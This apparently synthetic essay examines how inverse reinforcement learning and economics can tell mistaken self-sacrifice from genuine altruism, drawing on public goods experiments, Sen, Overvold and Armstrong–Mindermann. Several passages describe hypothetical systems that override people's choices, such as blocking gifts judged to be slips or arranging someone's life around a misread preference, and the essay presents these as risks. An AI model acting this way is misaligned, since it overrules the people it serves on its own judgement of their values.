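# When observed human self-sacrifice should count as error in preference inference

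## What a costly act tells a system that infers preferences

Preference inference means working out what a person values from their choices. Economists do it to predict how people would respond to a new tax or price. Computer scientists do it to build machines that act as people would want, usually by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). An IRL system takes in a record of a person's behaviour and returns a reward function that makes sense of it. The function assigns a number to each outcome or act to represent how much the person values it.

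Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and explain why reward functions are useful. It is often unclear what reward to write down for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, but people can demonstrate both. A machine that has the reward behind the demonstrations can handle tables and eggs that the demonstrations didn't include. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24 per cent.

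Route choice is an easy case in one respect, because the traveller who picks a bad road bears the delay. A harder case is self-sacrifice, an act that leaves the actor materially worse off than an available alternative would and that helps others or keeps to a principle. Examples include giving money to a stranger, taking the worst shift so that a colleague can go home, and handing back excess change. Such an act may or may not be an error. An error is a choice that falls short of a stated standard, such as the person's own informed judgement, and going against self-interest does not by itself make an act an error.

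### The planner and the noise

What people do depends on their values, but also on what they forget, how far ahead they plan and what false beliefs they hold. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) includes all such biases and limits in the planner, the process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. It represents a person as a planner paired with a reward function. A pair is compatible with a given behaviour if the planner, working from that reward function, produces exactly that behaviour.

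Suppose somebody gives away $10. The gift is compatible with a reward function that counts only the giver's own money and a planner that makes mistakes, but also with a reward function that counts the recipient's money too and a planner that makes none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) observe in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* that any particular behaviour can be explained either by a term in the reward function or by a bias in the planning. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone never singles out one pair of reward function and planner, so every IRL system has to assume something about the planner before it starts.

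The most common assumption is logit choice, which the machine-learning literature calls Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person picks option x is

P(x) = exp(U(x)/μ) / Σ exp(U(y)/μ)

where U(x) is the value of option x to the person and the sum runs over every option y open to them. The noise scale μ sets how random the behaviour is. With μ near zero the best option wins almost every time. With a very large μ, differences in value wash out and the person might as well draw lots. Many IRL papers, among them Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, use the inverse of μ and write it β.

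In a logit choice model, mistakes become exponentially rarer as they cost more. The odds of choosing the worse of two options are exp(−d/μ), where d is the cost of the mistake and μ is the noise level. At μ = $5, a person makes a $1 mistake about 45% of the time and a $10 mistake about 12% of the time.

The randomness in the formula can have different sources. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, derive the formula by adding a random term to the value of each option and letting the person take the highest total. Logit choice results if the random terms follow a double exponential distribution. The random term may stand for confusion about the payoffs or bad arithmetic, or for a real part of the person's preferences that an outsider cannot see, in which case the person is not making an error. Kang (2026), in *A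 Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves a similar equivalence for whole sequences of choices. People respond to private shocks to their preferences in the economists' model and get a bonus for varying their choices in the IRL model, but both models produce the same choice probabilities. The source of the randomness matters a good deal when interpreting a gift, because either the giver made a mistake or the giver had a reason that day which the observer missed.

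### Giving in the laboratory

Much of the evidence on costly giving comes from an experiment called the public goods game. Each of n players starts with a sum of money and decides, at the same time as the others, how much to pay into a common pot. Every dollar in the pot pays m dollars to every player, including those who paid in nothing. The experimenter sets m below 1 and n times m above 1. With four players and m = 0.5, someone who pays in a dollar has a net loss of 50 cents, while the group receives $2. A player who wants only money should pay in nothing, whatever the others do.

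*Altruism in Experiments* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund, 2007) reports that average giving stays significantly above zero when experimenters vary the group size, the stakes, the return, and whether players keep the same partners.

Some of this apparent kindness may be error, because players cannot contribute less than nothing, so any mistake by a selfish player looks like a gift. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, write that when selfish players do best by giving nothing, "any contribution is a type of error", and they add that the error may lie with the player or with the economist who modelled the player's preferences. This bias can be large. In the four-player game above, with $10 for each player, the formula of Anderson and colleagues predicts that players who care nothing for one another will contribute an average of $4.18 at a noise scale of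 $5 and $1.93 at a noise scale of $1. Andreoni and colleagues, however, attribute about half of all cooperation in these games to people who understand that they could keep their money and let others pay, but give anyway.

Goeree and colleagues measure how much such people care by writing a person's utility as their own money plus a times the total money of others. The altruism weight a is the most a person will give up for one unit of gain to someone else, so at a = 0.1 they will pay up to 10 cents to get another person a dollar. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use nearly the same expression in IRL, but with the average reward of the others instead of the total. Their weight can also be negative. At −1, an agent values harm to others as much as its own gain. They warn against inferring motives directly from actions,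 because the same behaviour could come from a wish to help, to harm or to manipulate.

A person may also enjoy the act of giving, whatever it does for the recipient. Economists call this warm glow, a term that goes back to Andreoni's *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990). Anderson and colleagues model it as a fixed amount of utility for each dollar contributed. Changing how much the recipient gains distinguishes warm glow from concern for the recipient. Someone who cares about the stranger gives $10 more readily if the stranger receives $30 rather than $12, while warm glow is the same in both cases.

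This distinction matters to a machine that acts on a person's behalf. If the person cares about the stranger's gain, a cheaper way of getting the $30 to the stranger is an improvement. If the person wants the warm glow, a machine that quietly makes the transfer itself takes away what the person valued. Experimental results differ on how much each motive contributes to giving. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie find that warm glow is weak and that concern for the recipient largely explains giving. Andreoni and colleagues compare earlier studies with opposite results and conclude that both motives are probably significant.

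### Five readings of one gift

Now take a single observation. A person gives up $10, and a stranger gets $30.

The obvious reading is that the person cares about others, so their reward function includes the stranger's money (or the pleasure of giving it), and the planner worked correctly.

The person may also have given the $10 by mistake, by pressing the wrong key, misreading the instructions or thinking that the money would come back. In that case, the reward function may contain nothing about the stranger, and the planner alone explains the gift.

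The person may instead have acted on a principle. Perhaps they had promised to give, or believe that windfalls should be shared, and would have given even if another act had better served their own welfare, counting their concern for the stranger as part of that welfare. This is commitment, and it fits badly into a model with only a and μ. Goeree and colleagues say that their altruism term may reflect "altruism or a sense of obligation", so a positive estimate of a does not show which of the two motivated the person.

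The giver may also be acting from hidden self-interest, expecting a favour in return or wanting a reputation that will bring later benefits. If the return exceeds $10, the act was an investment rather than a self-sacrifice, and the observer saw the cost but not the return. Andreoni and colleagues describe a test of this in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by not cooperating. Subjects played 20 separate games of ten rounds, while a control group kept changing partners and so could not build reputations. Reputation explained some of the cooperation but not all of it, and the experimenters estimated that about 20% of subjects had to be genuinely altruistic. Reputation seems to matter less in public goods games. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996), in *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments*, attribute the excess giving to random variation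 in behaviour together with a few altruistic players.

The last reading is social pressure, where the person would rather not give but dislikes saying no. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) ran a door-to-door fund-raiser in which some households received a flyer with the exact time of the visit, so they could choose whether to be home. They estimate that turning a solicitor away feels as bad as losing $3.80 if the charity is based in the same state and $1.40 if it is based elsewhere, and that the campaigns on average left potential donors worse off. A donor who gives under this pressure isn't making a mistake, because giving may well be the better option once the solicitor is at the door. But a system that took the donation as a wish to support the charity, and arranged more visits, would harm the donor.

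### Three accounts of the same rate of giving

One gift is weak evidence, so suppose the system observes the same person facing the same choice many times, and the person gives 20% of the time. The person's utility is their own money plus a times the stranger's money. Giving costs the person $10 and brings the stranger $30, so it changes utility by 30a − 10 dollars, which is a gain only if a is above one third.

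Under logit choice the odds of giving are exp((30a − 10)/μ). The observed odds are 20 to 80, or one quarter. Taking logarithms gives 10 − 30a = 1.386μ, which is one equation with two unknowns. Three of its solutions are these:

| Altruism weight a | Change in utility from giving | Noise scale μ | Predicted rate of giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$10 | 7.21 | 20% |
| 0.2 | −$4 | 2.89 | 20% |
| 0.3 | −$1 | 0.72 | 20% |

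With a = 0, the person is selfish and very erratic, and every gift was a mistake that cost them the full $10. With a = 0.3, the person cares about the stranger, chooses carefully, and narrowly prefers to keep the money. All three rows fit equally well, and a million more observations at the same price wouldn't change that, because they would only make the 20% estimate more precise. Telling the rows apart requires observing a choice at a different price. A spiteful person with a = −0.2 and μ = 11.54 would also give 20% of the time, as would a person who is indifferent to the stranger, gets a warm glow worth $6 from the gift, and has μ = 2.89.

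In every row a is below one third, so under the fitted weights giving is a mistake even for the person who cares about the stranger. This result comes from the model, because under logit choice with two options and one fixed set of values, the option that a person takes less than half the time is always the worse one. If μ instead measures reasons that the observer cannot see, the same 20% may contain no mistakes. For example, the stranger may have looked hungry on one occasion in five, and the person gave on those occasions.

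A system can do harm by mistaking values for errors or errors for values. Suppose it settles on a = 0 and begins to block the gifts as slips. Over 100 occasions the person keeps $200 and strangers lose $600. If the person's true weight was 0.3, those $600 were worth $180 to them, so the correction leaves them $20 better off by their own values. If they gave out of principle, or for reasons the observer missed, the system has overruled them. In the other direction, somebody who keeps overlooking a pre-ticked donation box looks generous, and a helpful system might set up a standing payment for them, turning an occasional oversight into a permanent loss. Chan and colleagues studied such misreadings using simulated people whose true rewards they knew. When they treated systematically biased people as merely noisy, the inferred rewards could be worse than the system's initial guess. In one of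 their examples, a short-sighted agent heads for a nearby reward because it cannot see a larger one further off, and a system that assumes logit choice infers that the agent does not much want the larger one.

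## Fixing what counts as a mistake before looking at the data

Suppose a woman on her way to work gives $10 to a man who says he has lost his train fare. He is lying, and he spends the money on lunch. She gave what she meant to give, but she believed something false about him. If asked, she would say that she would rather be fooled now and then than refuse people in trouble. An observer who counts every choice based on a false belief as an error will say she made one, while an observer who asks only whether she stands by what she did will say she didn't. They agree on every fact but disagree about what counts as an error, so watching her for another year would not settle the matter.

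A system for preference inference needs a standard too, and its statistical model does not provide a neutral one. Under logit choice, every gift from the person who gave 20% of the time counted as a mistake, because the model measures choices against the fitted values. Whether those values are the right standard is a separate question. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that expected utility theory, the account of rational choice behind most such models, does not determine which preferences are acceptable. Designers should also choose the standard before they see the data, because otherwise they can dismiss whatever giving they find odd as noise.

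### Slips, misunderstandings and false beliefs

The least controversial errors are slips, in which a person does something other than what they meant to do. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Nobody concludes from this that the visitors like danger. A gift looks like a slip when there is evidence that the donor intended something else. For example, the donor might cancel the payment within a minute, or have written "$50" in the memo line of a $5,000 transfer. An unusual amount is weaker evidence. A bank that blocks every payment far out of line with a customer's history will stop slips, but it will also stop a deliberate donation from a customer who has just seen pictures of an earthquake. A check for slips also won't flag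 anything that the person intended, however confused the intention was.

A player in a public goods game can press the key she meant to press and still misunderstand the rules. If she thinks each dollar in the pot pays her $1.50, when it really pays her 50 cents, she is contributing to make money. Experimenters check for this by quizzing players about the payoffs and by seeing whether contributions fall after an explanation. But a wrong quiz answer isn't enough to classify a contribution as a mistake, because a player who gets the arithmetic wrong may also want to help the group and would contribute the same dollar if she knew the right figures. Her misunderstanding makes the contribution a mistake only if she would have chosen differently without it.

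The same condition applies to beliefs about the wider world. A donor who understands the donation form may still think that a charity vaccinates children when its director is pocketing the money. If she would have kept her money had she known, the gift was an error by this standard. The gift at the station was also an error as a single act, though a policy of giving in response to such stories may not be, if the woman has a fair idea of how many are false.

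Bad luck is different from false belief. If a kidney donor knows that some transplants fail, and the recipient's transplant then fails, the donor believed nothing false. Anyone who judges choices by their outcomes will still count the donation as a mistake, as they will any reasonable risk that turns out badly.

A harder case is a person who knows the facts but not what living with them will be like. Carbonell (2014), in *Sacrifices of Self*, describes William Queen, a federal agent who went undercover in a Californian motorcycle gang. Queen had prepared for the violence, the guns and the drugs, but had not foreseen how far the role would change him. His long hair and beard made him look like a criminal wherever he went, so he could no longer take his children to a film or be seen in public as their father, and he regretted taking the assignment. His decision rested partly on a false belief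 about how the assignment would affect him, so by this standard it may have been an error. An act that is partly a mistake can also be a sacrifice, and Carbonell counts Queen's loss as one because people can take on admirable projects without realising that the projects will harm them.

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a demanding standard for how much a person has to know. On his account, the desires that matter are those a person would have after full exposure to the available information, while keeping it firmly and vividly in mind. This standard can count refusals as errors as well as gifts. Someone who vividly pictured the recipient's hunger might give more, in which case the error was keeping the $10. A designer who checks gifts for missing information but never checks refusals has already decided that keeping the money is normal.

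### The person's own considered judgement

More information does not prevent every error. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, mentions someone who avoids the dentist despite knowing vividly that going would be better in the long run. Giving can go wrong in the same way. A man decides in January what he can afford to give to charity, pledges three times as much at a dinner in March after some wine, and regrets it the next morning. Without any slip or false belief, he acted against his own considered judgement, and his January budget and his regret are both evidence of this.

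This standard has an advantage for preference inference because it judges acts by the person's own view of what matters. It works badly when that view is worse than the act. Appel (2021), in *Three Papers in Ethics*, recalls Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim while believing it is wrong. If acting against one's considered judgement is an error, Huck made one, and a system that inferred his values from his stated principles would help him turn Jim in to correct it. Most readers think Huck's concern for Jim shows his values better than the rule he was breaking.

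One repair is to count a judgement as "considered" only if it has survived the person's own examination. In *Rationality and Freedom* (2002) the economist Amartya Sen treats rationality as subjecting one's aims, as well as one's choices, to reasoned scrutiny. Huck took his belief about slavery from the people around him and never examined it, so it would not qualify. But this standard requires evidence that a judgement has survived examination, which a person's first answer to a question will seldom provide. It also leaves a worry about people who are able to scrutinise their aims but whose upbringing taught them that their own interests count for little.

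### Why self-interest is not a standard of error

A simpler rule would count any choice against the chooser's own interest as an error. This rule fails as a standard of error, though it looks objective and is often good enough for predicting what a firm will charge or a commuter will pay. Why it fails depends on what "interest" means.

If a choice counts as a mistake whenever it leaves the person worse off in money, health, comfort and pleasure, then every self-sacrifice is a mistake by definition, and that standard needs a justification. The usual account of practical rationality, on which people are rational if they take effective means to their ends, doesn't provide one. Schmidtz points out in *Reasons for Altruism* that this account does not assume that people care about anyone's welfare, including their own. An egoist can answer that reason itself requires people to put their own good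 first, but that is a moral claim, which no record of behaviour could support. Derek Parfit also challenged it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Egoists think it irrational to ignore a pain merely because it lies in the future, so they have to explain why it is rational to ignore a pain merely because it belongs to somebody else.

The self-interest standard also makes good evidence useless. Suppose a person gives up $10 on 20% of occasions when a stranger would receive $30, and on 60% of occasions when the stranger would receive $60. A selfish but erratic chooser would lose $10 either way, and so should give equally often in both cases. The difference is therefore a strong sign that the person cares about the stranger. Someone applying the self-interest standard would instead record 20 errors per hundred choices in the first case and 60 in the second, and conclude that the person makes more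 mistakes when the gifts do more good.

If a person's interest is whatever they most want, including good things for other people, a gift no longer counts as an error merely because it costs money. But people who act freely and knowingly do what they most want, so they can't act against their interest, and the definition alone gives no way to identify mistakes. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, called this "definitional egoism". He saw little merit in a long debate over the proper definition of rationality, and thought that calling every departure from self-interest irrational made the definition arbitrarily narrow.

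### Sympathy and commitment

Sen himself proposed separating two kinds of concern for others. Sympathy is concern that directly affects a person's own welfare, as when knowing that others are being tortured makes somebody sick. Commitment is a willingness to act against the torture because it is wrong, whether or not the thought of it causes distress. In its simplest form, commitment means choosing an act that a person expects will leave them worse off than an available alternative.

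Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy politely invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first is annoyed. When asked which he would have taken, he says the small one. The second boy replies that he has nothing to complain about, since the small apple is the one he got. The reply would be fair if the first boy had enjoyed seeing his friend with the large apple. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken the small apple out of good manners while still wanting the large one.

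Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that the distinction depends on a person's reason for choosing, and that the welfare they expect from the choice does not settle it. Someone may know that helping will feel good and still help out of duty. Acting from sympathy also doesn't require aiming at one's own pleasure, which may be a side effect of wanting the other person to do well.

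The distinction between sympathy and commitment matters when a system counts a loss of welfare as a mistake. Suppose somebody with an altruism weight of 0.5 can give up $10 so that a stranger gets $30. By the values that guide their choice, giving is worth 0.5 × 30 − 10 = $5, and at a noise scale of $5 they give about 73% of the time. If the weight comes from sympathy, the gift leaves them better off by the equivalent of $5. If it comes from commitment, the gift may leave them $10 worse off, and they know it. A system that protected their welfare would encourage the gift in the first case and block it in the second, although the choices look the same.

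Sen complained that economic theory uses a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, their welfare, their idea of what they should do, and their actual choices. He wrote that somebody with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". A reward function in inverse reinforcement learning often fills the same four roles. The designer fits it to a person's choices, interprets it as what the person values, and then has a machine maximise it as though it were the person's good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related objection, that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, so a utility function alone leaves out much of what moved the person to act. A formal model of commitment has to include some of those reasons and values.

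### If welfare is getting what one most wants

Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, showed that using a single ordering to represent both choice and welfare causes serious problems. He argued against the view that an act is in a person's interest if it is what they would most want to do, all things considered, if they had complete information.

1. An act is a self-sacrifice only if the person does it voluntarily, expects to lose by it, and correctly believes that some alternative would have been better for them.
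2. If an act is voluntary, it is the act the person most wants to do.
3. If the person is also fully informed, it is the act they most want in the light of the facts.
4. A person's welfare consists in getting what they most want in the light of the facts.
5. So no alternative to an informed and voluntary act could have been better for the person.
6. So no informed and voluntary act is a self-sacrifice.

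Overvold's example is a father of four who cannot pay for his sons' college education but owns a large life insurance policy. After careful thought, he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The insurer pays, and the sons finish college and live happily. The father wanted this more than anything else, so on the view Overvold is attacking, he did what was best for himself and sacrificed nothing. Overvold takes this as a reason to reject the fourth premise.

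Designers who read an IRL system's fitted reward function as the person's welfare rely on that premise. They must treat any act that leaves the person worse off as a failure to choose what that person most wanted, so they must conclude that the father either made a mistake or was no worse off.

In *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, Mariqueo-Russell (2023) finds that the argument rests on four assumptions: that all desires affect welfare, that only desires motivate altruistic acts, that satisfying a person's present desires is always best for that person, and that desires always motivate in proportion to their strength. Philosophers have denied each of them.

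Overvold holds that a desire bears on a person's welfare only if its object could not come about unless the person existed at the time. The sons could graduate without a living father, so their graduation does not count toward his welfare, and his death is a sacrifice again. Brandt, in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, finds the restriction counterintuitive. Heathwood objects that if somebody's heart's desire is for their team to win tonight, and it wins, then things went well for them tonight in at least that respect. The restriction can also count too many desires. David Sobel raises this problem for acts that people do on principle, and Appel illustrates it with a boy who admits that he cut down a cherry tree because he wants to be honest, though this harms him greatly. His honesty requires his existence, so the confession may count as self-interested on Overvold's test.

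Others argue that desires are not the only motives, since people may sometimes act on the belief that something is right without wanting to do it. Overvold anticipated this objection and uses "want" for any motivational factor, so a person who acts from duty wants to do their duty. Reward functions are usually just as broad, because modellers include whatever they need to reproduce the behaviour. This breadth is harmless when modellers only use the function to predict choices, but it causes problems when they treat the function's total as the person's good.

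Heathwood answers that the life a person most wants may not be the one in which they get the most of what they want. The father, looking ahead, prefers the short life in which his sons go to college. But if he had lived, he would have got over the disappointment and spent decades wanting things and getting them. If we add up the satisfied and frustrated desires in each life, the long one is far better for him. He knowingly chose the short one, so he made a real sacrifice. On this account, welfare still depends entirely on a person's desires, including desires for other people's good, and even an informed person can choose what is worse for them.

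The answer is harder to defend when the whole sacrifice takes place in one evening. Heathwood imagines Alice, who badly wants to go dancing with friends but spends Friday night at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right. If she wants to be at the soup kitchen throughout the evening, she seems to be getting what she most wants. Heathwood replies that the comparison with going dancing has to use the desires she would have had at the disco, where she might soon have stopped thinking about the soup kitchen. If instead she would have spent the night among her friends wishing she were serving soup, Heathwood concludes that staying away from the disco did not make her worse off on balance. Appel agrees that the soup kitchen was best for her in that case but still thinks she acted self-sacrificially.

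Connie Rosati drops the requirement that a sacrifice be a net loss. In the passage Appel quotes, she allows that a person can sacrifice one part of their good for another, provided that they act out of regard for the value or good of something else and that what they give up is also a sacrifice of self. Carbonell cites Rosati's summary of the central cases as "life, limbs, and loves", where loves include the projects and relationships around which a person organises their life. This fits the father well. Appel objects with the example of a graduate student who gives her savings of several thousand dollars to famine relief. The money was not part of who she was, yet few people would deny that she made a sacrifice. Appel would instead compare the costs the person weighed with the selfish benefits that motivated them. In 2018, Mamoudou Gassama climbed the outside of a Paris apartment block to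 save a dangling child, and he later received French citizenship for it. He may well have ended up better off, but he still took the risk for the child's sake.

Mariqueo-Russell denies that desires always motivate in proportion to their strength. A weaker desire to help can win out over a stronger desire for something else, leaving the person worse off. Whether such a sacrifice is irrational depends on which desire the person's own judgement supports. The strength of the desires alone does not determine that, though many sacrifices sound irrational when described only in terms of strength.

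None of these replies is generally accepted, but a system that infers preferences doesn't need to settle which is right. It needs to separate the values that guide a person's choices from how well the person's life goes, and to measure errors against those values. Defining self-sacrifice by material loss helps because we can tell that the student lost her savings without first deciding whether she was better off for it.

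### Sacrifices that people learned to make

In "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973), Thomas Hill describes a wife who defers to her husband in everything. She buys the clothes he likes, invites the guests he wants, and moves to another city for his job without giving much weight to her own friendships. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She believes this is a woman's proper role. She isn't confused about the facts of her marriage, and she endorses the way she lives. Hill objects that she fails to understand or value her own rights. She could give way to her husband without servility if she knew she was entitled to refuse, but without that knowledge she isn't waiving a right, just as a creditor can't forgive a debt she doesn't know she is owed.

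Other writers trace such attitudes to a person's circumstances. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), describes adaptive preferences, which change to fit whatever a person can get, like those of the fox who decides that the grapes out of reach are sour. He distinguishes this change, which happens without the person noticing, from deliberately training oneself to want less. Evidence for it would be a preference that changes only because the options changed. But many sensible preferences also grow out of limits. Someone who took up teaching because medical school turned her down can come to love it for good reasons. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), looks at what a person is content to go without. If a woman is content without schooling, bodily safety or control over her own property, Nussbaum does not take this as proof that she has no claim to them. This approach identifies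 the deferential wife's case more reliably than Elster's test, but it relies on a list of goods that some people will reject after careful thought.

One objection is that this is paternalist, because an outsider who calls a woman's sacrifice the product of oppression treats her as a dupe when she may not be one. A woman who eats only after her husband and sons have eaten may believe that she deserves less food, or she may know that her security depends on their goodwill and be making the best bargain available to her. In the second case her sacrifice is partly an investment, and the injustice lies in her options. Serene Khader takes this objection seriously in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), but she still considers a preference suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, if it formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and if the person would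 probably revise it on reflection and under better conditions. She does not assume that people with such preferences lack autonomy, and she wants outsiders to work out with them what should change.

Defenders of the idea can also say that judging a sacrifice to be mistaken gives nobody permission to prevent it. This is a good reply between people, since friends often think each other mistaken without interfering. It is weaker for a machine that maximises whatever reward function it has inferred, because once the machine classifies the wife's deference as error, it starts to act against it. The most important requirement in Khader's account is therefore that the person would revise the preference. She can supply evidence of this herself, after seeing options she did not have before. The requirement also protects against a one-sided use of the test. A designer who asks where generosity came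 from should also ask where greed came from, since parents and advertisers teach selfishness too.

### Discarding only the faulty choices

In "Beyond Revealed Preference" (2009), the economists Bernheim and Rangel propose a way to avoid these judgements about values. They describe each choice by the options available and the conditions under which the person chooses, such as the time of day or which option is the default. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. The analyst starts by counting every choice and may discard one only if evidence from outside the choices, such as from psychology or neuroscience, shows that the person's attention, memory or understanding of the options failed under those conditions.

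The proposal is cautious when applied to giving. If somebody overlooks a pre-ticked donation box, and an eye-tracker shows that they never looked at it, the analyst can discard the donation. Suppose instead that somebody who understands both situations gives when a fund-raiser stands at the door but never gives by post. The analyst has to keep both choices and conclude that they do not rank giving against keeping. The same applies to a person who gives on 20% of occasions under identical conditions, because they sometimes choose each option. Under the logit model the rarer choice is a mistake, whereas Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves the matter open. Their rule would also keep all of the deferential wife's choices, since her attention and memory work perfectly well.

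In "Preference purification and the inner rational agent" (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the broader project of removing errors from people's choices to find their underlying preferences. They say that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Their example is a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the display. Even with unlimited attention, memory and reasoning ability, he may still want whichever he sees first. Neither choice involves faulty reasoning, and there is no basis in psychology for assuming that he has a settled underlying preference between the two.

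Giving often depends on how the need is presented. A person may give after seeing a photograph of one hungry child but keep the money after reading a table of statistics, and perfect reasoning need not favour either response. If Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden are right, a system should not try to infer the amount that the person's inner rational self would have given. Their objection is weaker in the cases where Bernheim and Rangel's rule works best. A donor who types an extra zero had an actual intention, which the analyst can find in a memo line or a phone call without assuming an inner agent. The objection also allows the use of considered judgement, as long as that means what people say when they actually reflect and not what they would say if they were ideally rational.

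### Five cases

The table shows what would make each of five costly acts an error under each standard. Under the self-interest standard, all five would normally be errors from the start, which is another sign that this standard distinguishes little between acts.

| | Slip | Misunderstood terms | False belief | Own considered judgement | Oppression or manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor who misplaces a decimal point | Yes | No | Only about the figure typed | Yes, if the donor wants the money back | No |
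| Living kidney donor | No | If nobody explained the operation | If the true odds would have changed the decision | If the donor gave in against their better judgement | If the family taught the donor to count for less |
| Whistleblower | No | If they wrongly thought the law protected their job | If they would have kept quiet knowing that nothing would change | If they acted in a rage and disown it | If someone manipulated them into it |
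| Soldier who covers a grenade | No | No | If a safer way to save the others was open | Only earlier attitudes can show it | If the training worked by deceit |
| Spouse who gives up a career | No | If they misread the terms of their leave | If going back to work is harder than they thought | If they think it wrong and yield anyway | If they have learned that their work matters less |

The donor who meant to give $50.00 and gave $5,000 is the clearest case of a mistake. If the donor then hears what the money will do and decides to let the gift stand, the transfer was still a slip, but the decision to leave it is a separate choice and is evidence of generosity. A system should therefore record the two separately and learn about the donor's values only from the decision.

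A living kidney donor undergoes major surgery with no medical benefit and a small risk of death. Most of the evidence the standards call for can be obtained, because there is time to explain the odds, ask again some weeks later, and talk to the donor away from the family. If the donor understands the operation and still wants to go ahead, the size of the sacrifice is no evidence of a mistake. The donation may not even reduce the donor's welfare. A woman who gives a kidney to her husband may gain years with him, which on Heathwood's account could leave her better off overall. On Rosati's account, she may still have made a self-sacrifice.

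A whistleblower who reports fraud, loses the job and sees the fraud continue had a false belief if they expected the report to work. The report was an error only if they would have stayed silent without that belief. Many people in this position would have reported the fraud anyway, because they were not willing to be part of it. Their belief about success didn't affect the decision, and the report is an instance of what Sen calls commitment. A system that considers only outcomes will tend to classify the report as an error, because the whistleblower suffered a large personal loss and the fraud continued.

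A soldier who covers a grenade has a second or two to act and usually cannot be interviewed afterwards. Lack of deliberation does not make the act a slip, since people form intentions quickly when they have already settled what matters to them. The evidence has to come from how the soldier had previously talked about comrades and behaved under fire. If the grenade turns out to be a dummy, the soldier was wrong about the grenade but acted reasonably given what they could see. Training is harder to judge, because armies set out to produce people who will do this. If all deliberate shaping of values counted as manipulation, the act would be an error in almost every case, and most of what parents teach their children would also count as manipulation. A better test is whether the training depended on hiding things that would have changed the soldier's mind.

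Whether the spouse made a mistake depends on what "under pressure" means. If the husband threatens to take the children unless his wife stops working, giving up the job may be the best choice she has, much as giving can be the better option for a householder once the fund-raiser is at the door. In that case she made no mistake, and her choice is weak evidence of how she values her career. If nobody threatened anything and she takes it for granted that his work comes first, her case is closer to Hill's. She may also have weighed both careers as equals and decided that the family would do better this way. An observer who sees only the resignation letter cannot tell which of the three happened, and a system that interpreted the resignation as a preference for staying at home would then arrange her life around that preference.

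## Why no record of choices can settle the question

An observer with only a resignation letter has little data, but more records of behaviour would not settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour never singles out one pair of planner and reward function, even for an observer who knows the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation that could arise, including those that never will. That observer can already predict every gift and refusal, so watching the person any longer would add nothing.

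### Any values fit any behaviour

The equation p(R) = π means that the planner p, given the reward function R, produces exactly the policy π. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. The observer knows π and wants to recover p and R.

Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Suppose a woman gives $10 to a stranger. She may value the stranger's gain, detest it, or care only about the number of pigeons in the park, and with this planner she hands over the money in every case. Her behaviour alone therefore puts no restriction on what her values could be.

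The theorem also limits how well a machine can protect her. The regret of a machine's policy is how far its result falls short of the best it could have achieved, judged by her true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose the machine can either pass on her $10 or hold it back. Either choice could be the worst one, depending on whether she badly wants the stranger to have the money or badly wants to keep it. The machine can halve its worst-case regret by tossing a coin, but no policy can reduce it further.

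A planner that ignores its input is an absurd account of a human being, so the theorem can look like a trick. Absurd theories fit the data in every science, and scientists usually discard them in favor of simpler theories. The rest of the paper examines whether favoring simplicity would also work here.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. The shortest program for a planner and a reward function might not describe the sensible pair one hopes for. They construct three pairs, which they call degenerate, to show why.

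| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the woman who gives $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and gives by rote |
| Picks the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy prescribes, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
| Picks the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy prescribes, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is the worst thing she could do by her own values |

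All three pairs produce her behaviour exactly, and all three are short, because a program for any of them needs only a program for π and a few extra lines. No compatible pair can be much shorter than π, since a program that describes p and R can produce π in one more step, by applying p to R. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a few lines of the shortest possible.

This proof assumes that the programming language can briefly express operations such as "take the maximum" and "reverse the sign", as ordinary languages can. The assumption is necessary because program length depends on the language, and somebody could invent one in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair.

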